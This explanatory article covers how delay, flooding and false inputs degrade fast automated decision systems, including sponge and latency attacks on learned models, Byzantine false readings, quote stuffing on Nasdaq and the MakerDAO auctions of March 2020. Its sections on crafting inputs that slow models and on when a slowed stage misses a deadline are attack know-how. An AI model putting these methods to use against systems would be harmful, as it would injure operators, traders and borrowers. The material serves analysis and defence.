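# Delay and noisy inputs as a way to manipulate fast automated decision systems

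## How delay and noise degrade a fast decision

Many automated systems have to answer within a fixed, very short time. A trading program on a stock exchange may have a few microseconds (millionths of a second) to react to a price change. A self-driving car's perception software has tens of milliseconds to find a pedestrian in a camera image, and a program that bids in a blockchain auction may have minutes to outbid a rival. The *decision window* is the time within which an answer must arrive to be useful.

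People have attacked fast automated decision systems in two ways, both in practice and in experiments. The first is *flooding*, which means sending a system more inputs, or causing it more internal work, than it can handle in time. The second is filling its inputs with false or misleading data. Both work because a fast system can rarely wait, gather more information or check its data before it must decide. Some of the targets follow fixed rules written by programmers, and others use learned models such as neural networks.

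### From input to action

An input to a fast decision system waits in a queue until the system has capacity for it, passes through checks, and then reaches a model or a set of rules, whose output becomes an action. *Latency* is the time between an input's arrival and the system's output. *Slack* is the spare time between the system's normal latency and its deadline.

*LightTrader* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes such a chain for high-frequency trading. The exchange keeps a *limit order book*, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell with prices and quantities, and sends out a message whenever the book changes. The trading system unpacks the message, updates its own copy of the best few price levels and feeds recent snapshots to a neural network. The network predicts whether the price will rise, fall or stay the same, and a last stage turns the prediction into an order. Without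 the neural network, the chain takes about one microsecond on specialised chips. The network alone can add as much as several milliseconds if it has no dedicated hardware. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) reports latencies of a couple of microseconds for simple trading rules and a couple of hundred for predictive models, so a learned model can make the chain a hundred times slower even on good equipment.

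Checks also take time. *FinHardBench* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models design trading chips, divides the trading process into six stages: receiving the packet, decoding it, rebuilding the order book, computing the trading signal, checking risk and sending the order. The risk check comes after the model and before the action. None of the six stages is a *provenance check*, a step that verifies where a piece of information came from before the system acts on it. A firm that adds one slows down every trade, in a business where Fu and colleagues say a difference of two nanoseconds (billionths of a second) matters competitively.

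The chain can fail even without an attacker. Yoo and colleagues note that the gap between market messages varies from a few microseconds to a few seconds, that a few orders can trigger many others, and that bursts often accompany abrupt market changes. The load therefore often peaks when missing a message does the most harm. A system that falls behind drops messages or answers them too late. It can process several messages at once to clear the backlog, but each one then takes longer, and a batch that is too large also misses the deadline.

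An attacker can cause the same overload deliberately. They can also act further along the chain by putting false data into the inputs, triggering a check so that it blocks a sound decision, or giving the model a *crafted input* designed to exploit that kind of system. Designers must decide in advance on a *fallback*, which is what the system does when it has no valid answer in time, such as braking, holding a position or refusing a request. An attacker who profits from the fallback only has to make the system late.

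### Late, worse and steered answers

An attack can make a system's answers late, worse or steered. Late answers arrive after the decision window has closed, however good they are. Worse answers arrive on time but are wrong more often, in no particular direction. In *steering*, answers arrive on time and err in the direction the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning. An "availability breakdown" disrupts "timely and reliable access" to a system, while an "integrity violation" makes the system's outputs match the adversary's objective. Worse answers don't fit clearly into either category. *Random noise*, meaning errors that nobody has chosen with the system's weaknesses in mind, is enough to cause them, and is all a rival needs if it only wants a competitor to lose money.

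The harm from a late answer depends on what happens while the system is deciding. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on simulated versions of the video games Frogger and Snake that did not pause while it reasoned. The game advanced each time the model had produced a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models generate. If no move was ready, the game recorded a null action and went on. When the interval between game steps fell from 400 tokens to 50, agents that had learned in games that waited for them lost at least 97% of their reward. Agents that had learned under real deadlines lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one. Much of the loss under the shorter deadline therefore came from how the developers had trained the agents.

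Those agents also reasoned about a position that no longer existed. Giving the agent each new position while it was still reasoning raised its score on familiar Snake tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at an interval of 200 tokens, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50 tokens, where it had too little time to use the new information.

In trading, an answer may lose value gradually as it is delayed. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a simulated market where the price an agent obtained worsened steadily with its response time. A model with 14 billion parameters earned 17.20% in a day when it took 1,302 milliseconds to answer. The same model, compressed with little loss of quality, answered in 801 milliseconds and earned 23.14%. A weaker model with 7 billion parameters answered in 394 milliseconds but lost 12.94%. Switching to a smaller model to reduce delay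 may therefore produce worse answers. The test did not involve an attacker, and it replayed one day's prices for two shares under an assumed pricing rule, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

### Noise and time pressure together

A small calculation shows why delay and noise are partly interchangeable. Suppose a system must tell apart two equally likely states. Its readings have mean 0 in one state and d in the other, and each carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The system averages n readings and picks the state whose mean is closer to that average.

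Averaging shrinks the error's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n. The system goes wrong when the average strays past the midpoint, a distance of d/2. Its error rate is therefore

Φ(−d√n / 2σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, so that Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With d = 2:

| Situation | Noise σ | Readings n | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
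| Normal operation | 2 | 16 | 2.3% |
| Noise doubles | 4 | 16 | 15.9% |
| Only 4 readings arrive in time | 2 | 4 | 15.9% |
| Both at once | 4 | 4 | 30.9% |
| Noise doubles, system waits for more readings | 4 | 64 | 2.3% |

For a given d, accuracy depends only on the ratio √n/σ. Delaying three quarters of the readings therefore does as much harm as doubling the noise, and the attacker doesn't have to falsify anything. Compensating for doubled noise takes four times as many readings. If readings arrive at a steady rate, collecting them takes four times as long, and a system near its deadline doesn't have that much time.

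The trade-off between speed and accuracy is not universal. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), a theoretical study, predicts that more time leads to better choices when someone else decides when to stop. When the decider chooses when to stop, slower choices can be less accurate, because easy cases end early and are mostly answered correctly. The first case applies when a fixed deadline stops a system that would otherwise have kept collecting information.

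All of this assumes that the errors are independent. An attacker might control some of the 16 readings and make them look exactly like readings from the wrong state. With σ back at 2, four false readings raise the error rate to 15.9%, the same as doubling the noise. Eight put the average on the midpoint, so the system is wrong half the time, however many readings it collects in that proportion. With twelve, it is wrong 84% of the time. When more than half the readings are false, collecting more in the same proportion raises the error rate further, so with 48 false readings out of 64 the system is wrong 98% of the time.

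*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proved that one half is the smallest share of false sensors that can remove all information from the combined reports, whether the receiver averages them or uses any other rule. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may behave in any way, including lying together.) Below that share, a large enough network can still support reliable decisions, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025).

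A plain average is much more fragile than this if nothing limits the size of a reading. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single false contributor who knows the other values can set an average to anything it likes. In the example above, one reading that is off by 32 moves the average of the 16 readings by 2, the full distance between the states. The paper is about computers that train a model jointly, but the arithmetic is the same. Two colluders can also defeat a rule that picks the contribution closest to all the others, if one submits a value that shifts the centre and the other submits a value at the shifted centre.

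Their own rule, Krum, scores each contribution only against its nearest neighbours. With 16 contributors, it can withstand up to six false ones if the honest estimates are accurate enough. But it compares every contribution with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of contributors, while the computation for averaging grows in proportion to that number. A protection against false data can therefore slow down a system that is already short of time.

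### Attacks by volume and attacks by work

In an ordinary network denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so much traffic that the victim's connection or servers have no capacity left for anyone else. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such traffic, blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 251 exceeded one terabit per second, while 98% stayed under one gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Ten minutes is a short outage for a website, but a system that decides every 50 milliseconds would make 12,000 decisions in that time. Defenders limit how much any one source may send, filter out malformed traffic and keep spare capacity.

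A *latency attack* makes a system's computation take longer or use more resources, whether or not its answer changes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect of these attacks to the work that each request causes. Many learned models do more work for some inputs than for others. For instance, a language model generates text until it produces a stop signal, so a prompt that postpones the signal lengthens the computation. The harmful input can be well formed and of ordinary size, and it often passes the filters that stop a flood of traffic. It may also leave the answer unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy can miss the attack.

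The researchers who introduced "sponge examples", inputs built to maximise the computing resources a model uses, gave an early demonstration on a commercial translation service. A single input raised the service's response time from about one millisecond to several seconds, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). The effect may not be as large on other systems, since Gu and colleagues cite a later attempt that could not reproduce the original sponge results.

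### When a slowed stage misses the deadline

A slowdown of one component, even a dramatic one, need not make the whole system late. Gu and colleagues give a simple condition for when it does. Let T be the normal latency of the chain, D the deadline, and f the share of T that one stage takes up. If an attacker makes that stage A times slower, the latency of the whole chain grows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). The system misses its deadline only when this factor times T exceeds D, that is, when

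A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose a system normally takes T = 30 milliseconds to make a decision and has a deadline of D = 50 milliseconds, which leaves 20 milliseconds of slack. A stage that accounts for 6% of the normal time (f = 0.06) takes 1.8 milliseconds, so an attacker must slow it by a factor of about 12, to 21.8 milliseconds, to use up the slack. A stage that accounts for half the normal time (f = 0.5) takes 15 milliseconds, so slowing it by a factor of only about 2.3, to 35 milliseconds, has the same effect. A tenfold slowdown would therefore make the system miss its deadline if it affected the second stage, but not if it affected the first.

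Designers can also use this condition to test a stage. Most stages have a limit on their work, such as a maximum output length. If the slowdown at that limit is below the threshold, an attacker cannot cause a miss through that stage alone, whatever the input.

The formula assumes that the stages run in sequence and that nothing else changes. If stages run in parallel, a slowdown in one has less effect on the total time, so the threshold is higher. If work left over from one input delays the next, as it can in a shared queue, slowdowns that are individually harmless can add up to a missed deadline. A time-out or a cap on work cuts the computation short, so the system returns a truncated answer, drops data or refuses the request instead of answering late.

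An average value for T hides the busy moments, so a cautious designer would use a *tail latency*, for example the p99, which is the latency that 99% of requests stay below. If the p99 of the system above is 45 milliseconds, then when the system is that slow, an attacker has to slow the stage that takes half the time by a factor of only about 1.2.

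## Floods of cancelled orders in US stock markets

Trading programs on US stock exchanges sometimes place thousands of orders within a minute and cancel nearly all of them. Critics and researchers call this *quote stuffing*. The name suggests an intent to slow rivals by flooding the market's data systems, but most studies apply it to any large enough burst of cancellations. Researchers have measured these bursts in live markets and found worse trading conditions around them. They have had far less success showing that anyone sends them on purpose. Researchers also can't tell from market data whether the programs that received the messages followed fixed rules or used learned models.

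### The order book and its feeds

A *limit order* is an offer to buy or sell shares at a set price. It stays in the exchange's limit order book until someone accepts it. Suppose the book for one stock holds offers to buy 400 shares at $20.00 and 300 at $19.99, and offers to sell 200 at $20.02 and 500 at $20.03. The best bid is $20.00, the best ask is $20.02, and the two-cent difference is the *spread*. Someone who sells 500 shares immediately gets $20.00 for the first 400 and $19.99 for the other 100.

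Orders at the best price trade first. Among orders at the same price, Nasdaq ranks visible orders ahead of hidden ones and, within each group, earlier orders ahead of later ones (Yao, 2013, *Three Essays on Market Transparency*). A trader who cancels an order and places it again therefore loses the order's place in the queue.

The fastest firms read order-book messages from each exchange's *direct feed*. The *consolidated feed* comes from the Securities Information Processor, a slower, shared system that combines the exchanges' best prices into one national best bid and offer. US rules require a trading venue to send an order to the exchange with the best displayed price or offer a better price itself, so many orders depend on this feed.

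Earlier work cited in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) found that prices for active shares on the direct and consolidated feeds differ several times a second, usually for one or two milliseconds. Firms have traded on such gaps. In January 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that used differences between the feeds when handling retail investors' orders. A trader who could widen these gaps would have a reason to do so.

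### How a flood could help the sender

A deliberate attack would work like this:

1. The sender's program places a stream of orders for one share and cancels each within milliseconds.
2. The exchange processes every order and every cancellation, and publishes a message about each.
3. The messages arrive faster than a feed or a rival's computer can handle them, so they wait in a buffer.
4. A genuine price change joins the back of that buffer. Until rivals reach it, they act on a stale copy of the order book.
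5. The sender already knows what its own messages contain and can skip them, so it learns of the change first. It can then buy from a rival that is still offering the old price.

Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) point out in *Quote Stuffing* that the flood may also make one exchange lag behind the others, creating a price difference that the sender can exploit.

Stucchio, a former trader, argues instead that a flood makes more work for the sender than for its competitors. The sender receives a private acknowledgement of each order as well as the public message about it, while everyone else handles only the public message. The sender has to match the two, or it may mistake its own order for a rival's and start bidding against itself. He adds that most bursts reach only thousands of messages a second, while his laptop did eight million simple calculations in about 20 milliseconds.

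That comparison understates the work a trading system does on each message, since the system has to update its copy of the order book and may recompute its trading signal. One of the largest bursts that Gao and Mizrach found hit Google's shares on August 11, 2010, with more than 330,000 cancellations in each of five one-minute episodes. That is more than 5,500 a second, or about one every 180 microseconds if they were evenly spaced. A simple trading rule that responds in a couple of microseconds could easily have kept up, but a predictive model that needs a couple of hundred microseconds would have fallen behind if it had run afresh for every cancellation. A flood that doesn't harm rule-based traders could therefore overload slower learned models, although nobody has measured this in the market.

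### Nine years of Nasdaq messages

Gao and Mizrach examined every order message on Nasdaq's direct feed from 2008 to 2016, for about 7,000 shares and funds a day. They counted the messages in each minute of trading except the first and last five. They treated a message as high-frequency if it followed the previous one in the same chain of orders within 50 milliseconds, a speed only firms with expensive equipment can reach.

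A minute counted as an event if it had at least 500 fast cancellations, if that number was at least 30 standard deviations above the average for the same minute of the day over the previous 22 days, and if Reuters carried no news about the company on that day or on the days before and after. A quiet share that averages 10 fast cancellations in that minute, with a standard deviation of 5, would meet the second condition with 160 but still needs 500 to count. A busy share with an average of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500 needs 17,000. Bursts on the buying and selling sides of the order book were counted separately.

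By this definition, there were 673 events a day in 2008. The number peaked at 917 a day in 2011, spread over 273 shares and funds, and fell to 664 in 2012. From 2013 to 2016 it was about 30% of the 2008 level, or roughly 200 a day.

To measure the effects, Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after each burst with the same minute on the previous day. The median spread on Nasdaq rose from 0.200% to 0.234% of the share price, a modest change. The effect was larger at the 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of cases exceed, and it also appeared on exchanges other than Nasdaq, where the bursts had taken place:

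| Exchange | Price range, day before | Price range, after burst | Spread, day before | Spread, after burst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq | 0.43% | 1.11% | 1.21% | 1.55% |
| NYSE | 0.32% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Arca | 0.47% | 1.11% | 1.46% | 1.90% |
| Amex | 0.99% | 2.61% | 2.80% | 3.32% |

"Price range" is the gap between the highest and lowest bid within the minute, a measure of volatility. A wider spread makes every immediate purchase or sale more expensive, including for investors not involved in the burst.

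This comparison can't separate the effect of a burst from that of whatever triggered it. The news condition removes some of the problem and matters a great deal for large companies. It eliminated all of Apple's bursts, for example. But it works company by company, so it can miss a shock to the whole market. Gao and Mizrach illustrate the typical pattern of trading around a burst with data from April 23, 2013, when hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to report a false attack on the White House. Nasdaq's traffic also reached its highest one-minute count in the sample that day, more than 8.2 million messages.

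Trading rose during the bursts, and high-frequency firms took a larger share of it. At the 90th percentile, they accounted for 63% of Nasdaq volume during bursts in 2011, against 42% in the same minutes a day earlier. This is consistent with the senders profiting from slower rivals, but fast traders may simply be more active whenever a stock is volatile. Each 1,000 cancellations was associated with an extra 420 shares of high-frequency trading on average, in a regression that explained only 2.4% of the variation. The yearly figure ranged from 110 shares in 2011, the year with the most bursts, to 6,660 in 2013.

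### How many messages cause a millisecond of delay

Gao and Mizrach used the more precise time stamps available from August 2015 to measure how far the consolidated feed lagged behind the exchanges. For each share and day with a burst, they related the longest lag in each minute to the total number of Nasdaq messages and, separately, to the number of fast messages in that share during a burst. On average, the lag was one millisecond longer for every 80,210 additional messages across the market, or for every 268 additional fast messages in the affected share.

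The estimate for total traffic is more reliable than the one for bursts. Total traffic had a statistically significant effect in at least 95% of the regressions, while the extra effect of a burst was significant in only 11% to 15%. This weakness is partly to be expected, because each regression covers one share on one day, often with only a minute or two of flooding. For shares with at least five flooding events in a day, the extra effect was significant in 26% to 33% of regressions.

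If delay grew in proportion to messages, a burst of 330,000 cancellations would slow the feed by about four milliseconds at the market-wide rate, or by 1.2 seconds at the rate for the affected share. The shorter delay would matter only to very fast traders, while the longer one would leave anyone relying on the consolidated feed with badly outdated prices. The measurements establish that heavy traffic slows the feed, but not that a small flood aimed at one share reliably does so.

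### The test with six data channels

Gai, Yao and Ye used the way Nasdaq distributed its data to look for signs that traders were slowing it deliberately. Nasdaq sent messages through six channels and assigned each stock to one by the first letter of its ticker symbol, with A and B on the first channel, C and D on the second, and so on. Congestion on a channel affects every stock on it, so a trader can delay information about one stock by flooding another on the same channel with messages. Message counts for stocks on that channel would then tend to rise together. The assignment is a natural experiment because the alphabet has no economic meaning, which leaves little other reason for stocks on one channel to become busy at the same time.

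They used 2,377 shares and 55 trading days between March and June 2010. First they removed from each channel's message count the part that followed the whole market. Then they estimated, for each share,

messages in the share = a + β × market messages + γ × leftover channel messages + error,

leaving the share's own messages out of its channel's count. A positive γ for a share's own channel means that the share gets busy when others on that channel do, beyond what the market explains. Yao reports abnormally high co-movement within channels. Two further tests supported it: a discontinuity test, which compares cases on either side of a boundary, and a difference-in-differences test, which compares how two groups change over time.

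In *Know Thy Model*, David rebuilt the regression and ran it on random numbers. When every share drew its messages from the same distribution, no channel effect appeared. He then made a few shares on each channel ten times busier than the rest and varied the number of other busy shares from day to day. The regression now gave positive values of γ about as large as those in the study, although the data contained no flooding. A third version, with several levels of activity, gave the same result. David also objects that the study counted orders that led to trades, which are not quote stuffing, and that bursts may be too brief to show up in a regression over so many minutes.

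David's simulation shows that a positive γ isn't proof of flooding, but its set-up weakens the point. He seems to have drawn the number of busy shares at random separately for each channel, which made shares on the same channel become busy together. The real data show the same pattern, but he doesn't explain why shares that have only their first letters in common would follow it. He also didn't test the other two methods. The channel results are therefore some evidence of deliberate congestion, but they don't identify a sender or show how many of the individual bursts were attacks.

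### Accident, self-defence or attack

A burst of cancellations can be innocent, and according to Stucchio it is almost always a software fault. For example, a program might place an order when a signal is above a threshold and cancel it when the signal falls below. If the signal hovers near the threshold, random noise pushes it back and forth across, and the program places and cancels the same order thousands of times. Smoothing the signal prevents this but makes the program slower to respond to real changes.

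Two algorithms can also keep reacting to each other's quotes, as Egginton and colleagues describe. Developers can't easily find this fault in advance because they usually test a program on historical data, where the orders don't react to it. Stucchio compares the problem to two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. One always charged 1.27 times its rival's price, and the other always charged slightly less than its rival, until the price of a book about flies reached $23 million.

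Other traders cancel quickly to protect themselves. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread, but loses money if a better-informed trader accepts an outdated price. Gao and Mizrach cite a theoretical model in which this kind of risk management alone produces very short-lived orders. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) found that the median cancelled order lasted between 36 and 45 seconds, depending on the size of the company. Traders were much more likely to cancel within 100 milliseconds if the order actively matched a quote in the order book, which suggests that they were following the market closely. Self-protection is a better explanation for frequent cancellation than for hundreds of thousands of cancellations in a minute with no news.

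Stucchio's main argument against a deliberate motive is that quote stuffing loses money. Someone who keeps cancelling and replacing an order is always at the back of the queue. Small investors' orders go to traders further forward, and the sender trades only when someone sells enough shares to exhaust the queue. Such a seller often knows something other traders don't, and the price then moves against the sender. A sender could avoid this by placing orders far from the best price, where nobody will probably accept them, but many of the bursts did reach the best price. For the 90th percentile of common shares on Nasdaq in 2010, Gao and Mizrach counted 6,653 updates to the best quotes per trade after a burst, compared with 167 a day earlier. The sender of such a burst ran the risk that Stucchio describes, although larger profits elsewhere might have covered the loss.

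Settling the matter requires knowing whether the firm that sent a burst also made the profitable trades that followed. Nasdaq's feed usually doesn't show this, because traders can choose to remain anonymous.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

Quote stuffing became a public issue after the "flash crash". At about 2:40 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell 5% in five minutes. Hundreds of individual shares and funds then dropped, some to a penny or less, before recovering. Nanex, a market-data company, blamed high-frequency traders who had placed and cancelled thousands of quotes. Wall Street On Parade's *Flash Crash Report Raises Flags on Quasi Stock Exchanges Inside Wall Street* quotes Nanex's claim that the same pattern of "high, saturating quote traffic" appeared at the start of the drop and on April 28. No crash followed on April 28, so such a burst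 can't have been enough by itself to cause the crash.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their joint findings on the May 6 crash on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The agencies traced the crash to one large sale of futures, which set off further selling, and to the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy. Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that its analysis did not support the view that high-frequency traders had directly caused the crash, "perhaps through something called quote stuffing".

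A news story that a blog reposted as *order cancellation high frequency had* (2010) gives official figures for the data delays. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities reached the consolidated feed 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. The same quotes reached its direct feeds in eight thousandths of a second on average, at least 600 times faster. An executive of the exchange attributed the delay to a spike in message traffic, and the exchange was also upgrading its data systems at the time. The regulators found no evidence that the delays had triggered the crash, because the firms that supply most of the market's liquidity used direct feeds. But they accepted that the delays might have added to doubts about whether prices were accurate, which would have encouraged some firms to trade less.

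Berman's account of the interviews gives some support to this indirect effect. Firms said they had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and because they couldn't tell whether the movements were real or a fault in the data. This fallback protected each firm but removed buyers from the market when they were most needed. A flood of cancelled orders could trigger the same fallback just by making prices look unreliable, even among firms with fast feeds.

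The inquiry was also poorly suited to finding short floods. Berman says its staff generally grouped the data by minute and may have missed events that lasted less than a minute. Varma's *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* criticises the regulators for not interviewing retail investors, who may have sold in panic because of delayed figures. Executives of four exchange companies said they had seen no quote stuffing or abusive quoting that day, but they were also defending their own systems. The official conclusion is good evidence that quote stuffing didn't start the crash, but much weaker evidence that none took place.

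### Message limits, fees and penalties

Brokers and exchanges already restrict floods. Stucchio says that a trader may send only a limited number of messages in a set number of minutes, and that a firm may have to stop trading if it exceeds this limit or if too few of its orders lead to trades. A message limit is a type of *admission cap*, a limit on how many items may enter a resource-intensive stage of processing.

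The effect of a limit on the ratio of orders to trades depends heavily on the period over which the exchange measures the ratio. Stucchio calculates that a program sending orders at 100 times its usual rate for 0.1% of the time raises its total by only about 10%, which is within normal daily variation, so a daily limit would miss the burst. A per-second limit would catch it, but could also stop market makers from cancelling outdated prices during a sudden price move.

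After the crash, the founder of Nanex and other critics proposed charging a fee for cancellations above a certain rate and requiring quotes to stay in the book for a minimum time. A fee deters a sender only if it exceeds the expected gain. At one cent for each excess cancellation, a minute of the Google burst would have cost about $3,300. A minimum quote life would prevent flooding by rapid cancellation, but it would also expose market makers to better-informed traders for longer. An executive of the New York Stock Exchange warned that such rules could lead firms to leave the market to avoid risks they can't manage, which would leave other investors with fewer offers to trade against.

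The best-known penalties in this area were for conduct other than flooding. In 2010 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million for orders meant to mislead other traders about supply and demand, not to slow them down. The Citadel Securities fine concerned the use of price differences between feeds, not an attempt to create them. Prosecuting someone for flooding would require evidence of why they cancelled the orders, which the public data don't provide.

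Estimates of how common the practice is depend heavily on the definition and the year. Egginton and colleagues found that over 74% of US-listed securities had at least one burst in 2010, near the peak. The newest detailed count, by Gao and Mizrach, ends in 2016. They link the decline in bursts after 2012 to a falling share of high-frequency trading, so the decline doesn't show that limits or fees worked. Total traffic on Nasdaq fell from 383 million messages a day in 2011 to 238 million in 2013, then rose to 298 million in 2016 without a matching rise in bursts. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) cites more recent SEC statistics, including data on how long quotes for large shares lasted in early 2025. Such market-wide figures can reveal a general trend towards faster cancellation, but a burst of a few seconds in one share would hardly change them.

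## Network congestion and the MakerDAO auctions of March 2020

The losses from network congestion on March 12 and 13, 2020 are easier to count than those from quote stuffing, where it is hard to say who loses money or how much. Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly, became so busy that automated bidders in MakerDAO's auctions couldn't get their bids recorded in time. A few other bidders then won about $8.32 million of collateral for practically nothing. It is still unclear whether anyone caused the congestion on purpose.

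### Loans and ten-minute auctions

Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and runs programs that hold and pay out money under fixed rules. MakerDAO is a lending system built from such programs. A borrower locks ether in a *vault* and receives Dai, a currency designed to stay worth one US dollar. The ether must be worth at least 150% of the debt. If its value falls below that level, anyone can trigger a liquidation, in which the system takes the ether and auctions it to recover the debt plus a 13% penalty.

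Suppose a borrower locks 50 ether at $200 each and borrows 6,000 Dai. The vault can be liquidated when ether falls below $180. If the auction takes place at $160, the ether is worth $8,000 and the system needs 6,780 Dai. A buyer paying the market price would get about 42.4 ether for that sum, and the borrower would get the other 7.6 back. If someone wins with a bid of zero, the borrower gets nothing back, and 6,000 Dai remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

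Most bidders are programs called *keepers*. In the 2020 auctions, they began by offering rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot. Once a bid covered the debt and penalty, they competed by accepting less ether for the same payment. A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. There was no minimum opening bid, so a fair price depended entirely on competition.

The keepers therefore had ten minutes to decide, which is very long for a computer. As far as published accounts show, they used preset rules for bids and fees, not learned models. The delay came after they had decided, while their bids waited for Ethereum to record them.

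### How one dropped bid blocks the next

A bid on Ethereum is a transaction, and its sender offers a fee for each unit of computation, called the *gas price* and measured in gwei (billionths of an ether). The transaction waits in a pool of pending transactions, the *mempool*, until it enters a block. Each computer on the network, or node, keeps its own copy of this pool. In 2020, miners chose which transactions to put in the next block and generally took those with the highest gas prices first. When a node's pool is full, it drops the transactions with the lowest gas prices.

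Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday*, an analysis by a company that monitors the mempool, explains how a dropped bid can shut a keeper out:

1. A keeper sends its transaction number 7, a bid at a gas price that was adequate a few minutes earlier.
2. Gas prices rise. A node with a full pool drops the bid and keeps no record of it.
3. The keeper sends number 8, a bid in another auction, at a higher price. Ethereum processes the transactions from each address strictly in numerical order, so the node sets number 8 aside until number 7 arrives.
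4. Number 7 can't return, because its gas price is now below the minimum that the node accepts.
5. Every later bid from that address waits behind the gap.

Raising the fee on transaction 8 doesn't help if transaction 7 is missing. The keeper has to notice the gap and resend transaction 7 with a higher fee, which is difficult because some nodes may have the transaction while others don't. A keeper that bids in many auctions from one address is especially exposed to this problem.

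### March 12, 2020

Ether fell 43% that day, from $194 to $111, according to *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* by the blockchain data company Glassnode. Owners rushed to move ether to exchanges, and trading programs reacted to the fall. ConsenSys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks* reported that the average gas price rose to 78 gwei on March 12 and 85 gwei on March 13, then returned to about 12 gwei. Hourly averages reached almost 200 gwei on the first day and over 400 gwei on the second.

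MakerDAO's price feed fell behind and showed $166 when the market price was around $130. When the feed caught up, its price dropped by more than 20% at once, and many vaults became open to liquidation at the same time. Kjäer (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System*, counted almost 800 auctions that ended between 3 and 4 p.m., at a median price close to zero. Prices were much more reasonable from 5 to 11 p.m., but between 1 and 2 the next morning at least half the auctions again ended at prices near zero.

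Blocknative reconstructed one of them, auction 1866. At 15:59:50 UTC, a program submitted a bid of zero with a gas price of 200 gwei. The network recorded it 26 seconds later, and the ten-minute countdown began. At 16:08:01, with about two minutes left, a competing keeper sent a genuine bid at 450 gwei. It didn't get through because a node had dropped an earlier bid from the same address. At 16:15:31 the keeper tried again at 4,500 gwei, nearly 60 times the day's average gas price. The missing earlier bid blocked this one too, and the auction window had already closed five minutes before.

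Bids of zero won 1,462 of 3,994 auctions (36.6%) and cost vault owners $8.32 million in collateral, according to figures from a research team called whiterabbit, cited in CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*. The average loss in these zero-bid auctions was about $5,700, roughly the value of 50 ether, the largest lot the system sold at the time, at that day's lowest prices. Kjäer found slightly more auctions, 4,094 for vaults backed by ether, and MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) gives 4,447 in all, which would put the share won by zero bids at about a third.

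The lending system also ended up about 5.4 million Dai short. It covered most of the gap by creating 20,980 units of MKR, the token whose holders govern MakerDAO, and selling them for 5.3 million Dai, which diluted existing holders. The shortfall overlaps with the $8.32 million in lost collateral, part of which should have repaid the loans.

Kjäer also measured how many auctions of ether raised enough to cover the debt and penalty:

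| Period | Auctions | Covered the debt and penalty | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 18, 2019 to March 11, 2020 | 626 | 606 | 96.8% |
| March 12–13 | 4,094 | 1,210 | 29.6% |
| March 14–16 | 102 | 63 | 61.8% |
| March 17 to November 17 | 356 | 356 | 100% |

### The delayed price feed

MakerDAO's designers added a *deliberate delay* of about an hour before the system used each new ether price. One program took the median of the prices that approved sources submitted. A second program, the Oracle Security Module, stored that median as the "next" price and made it the current price an hour later.

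MakerDAO's technical documentation, *Oracle Security Module (OSM)*, explains that the delay gives people time to detect an attack on the price sources, such as one that sets a currency's price to zero. If the system used that price immediately, every vault holding the currency could be liquidated. During the delay, authorised users can stop the feed or erase the false price, and MKR holders can shut down the whole system.

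The delay also lets borrowers see the coming price and add ether or repay Dai before it takes effect. Kjäer estimates that borrowers rescued vaults with 21.53 million Dai of debt this way on March 12 and 13. Vaults with 18.14 million Dai of debt were liquidated over the same two days.

The outdated price was costly for vault owners who didn't act in time. When the feed priced ether at $166 but it actually traded at $130, a vault that appeared to hold exactly 150% of its debt held only about 117%, barely enough to cover the debt and penalty. The feed's price also fell in one large step. According to Glassnode, automatic vault-protection services were set to act when a vault approached 150%, but many vaults went straight from a safe level to below 150%. The resulting wave of auctions used up the keepers' Dai.

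The price was out of date because of network congestion as well as the deliberate delay. Glassnode blames high gas prices, which kept price updates waiting in the same queue as everyone else's transactions. Kjäer attributes a lag of about an hour between ether's fall and the wave of liquidations to the security module, which imposed the deliberate delay. The two delays probably added up.

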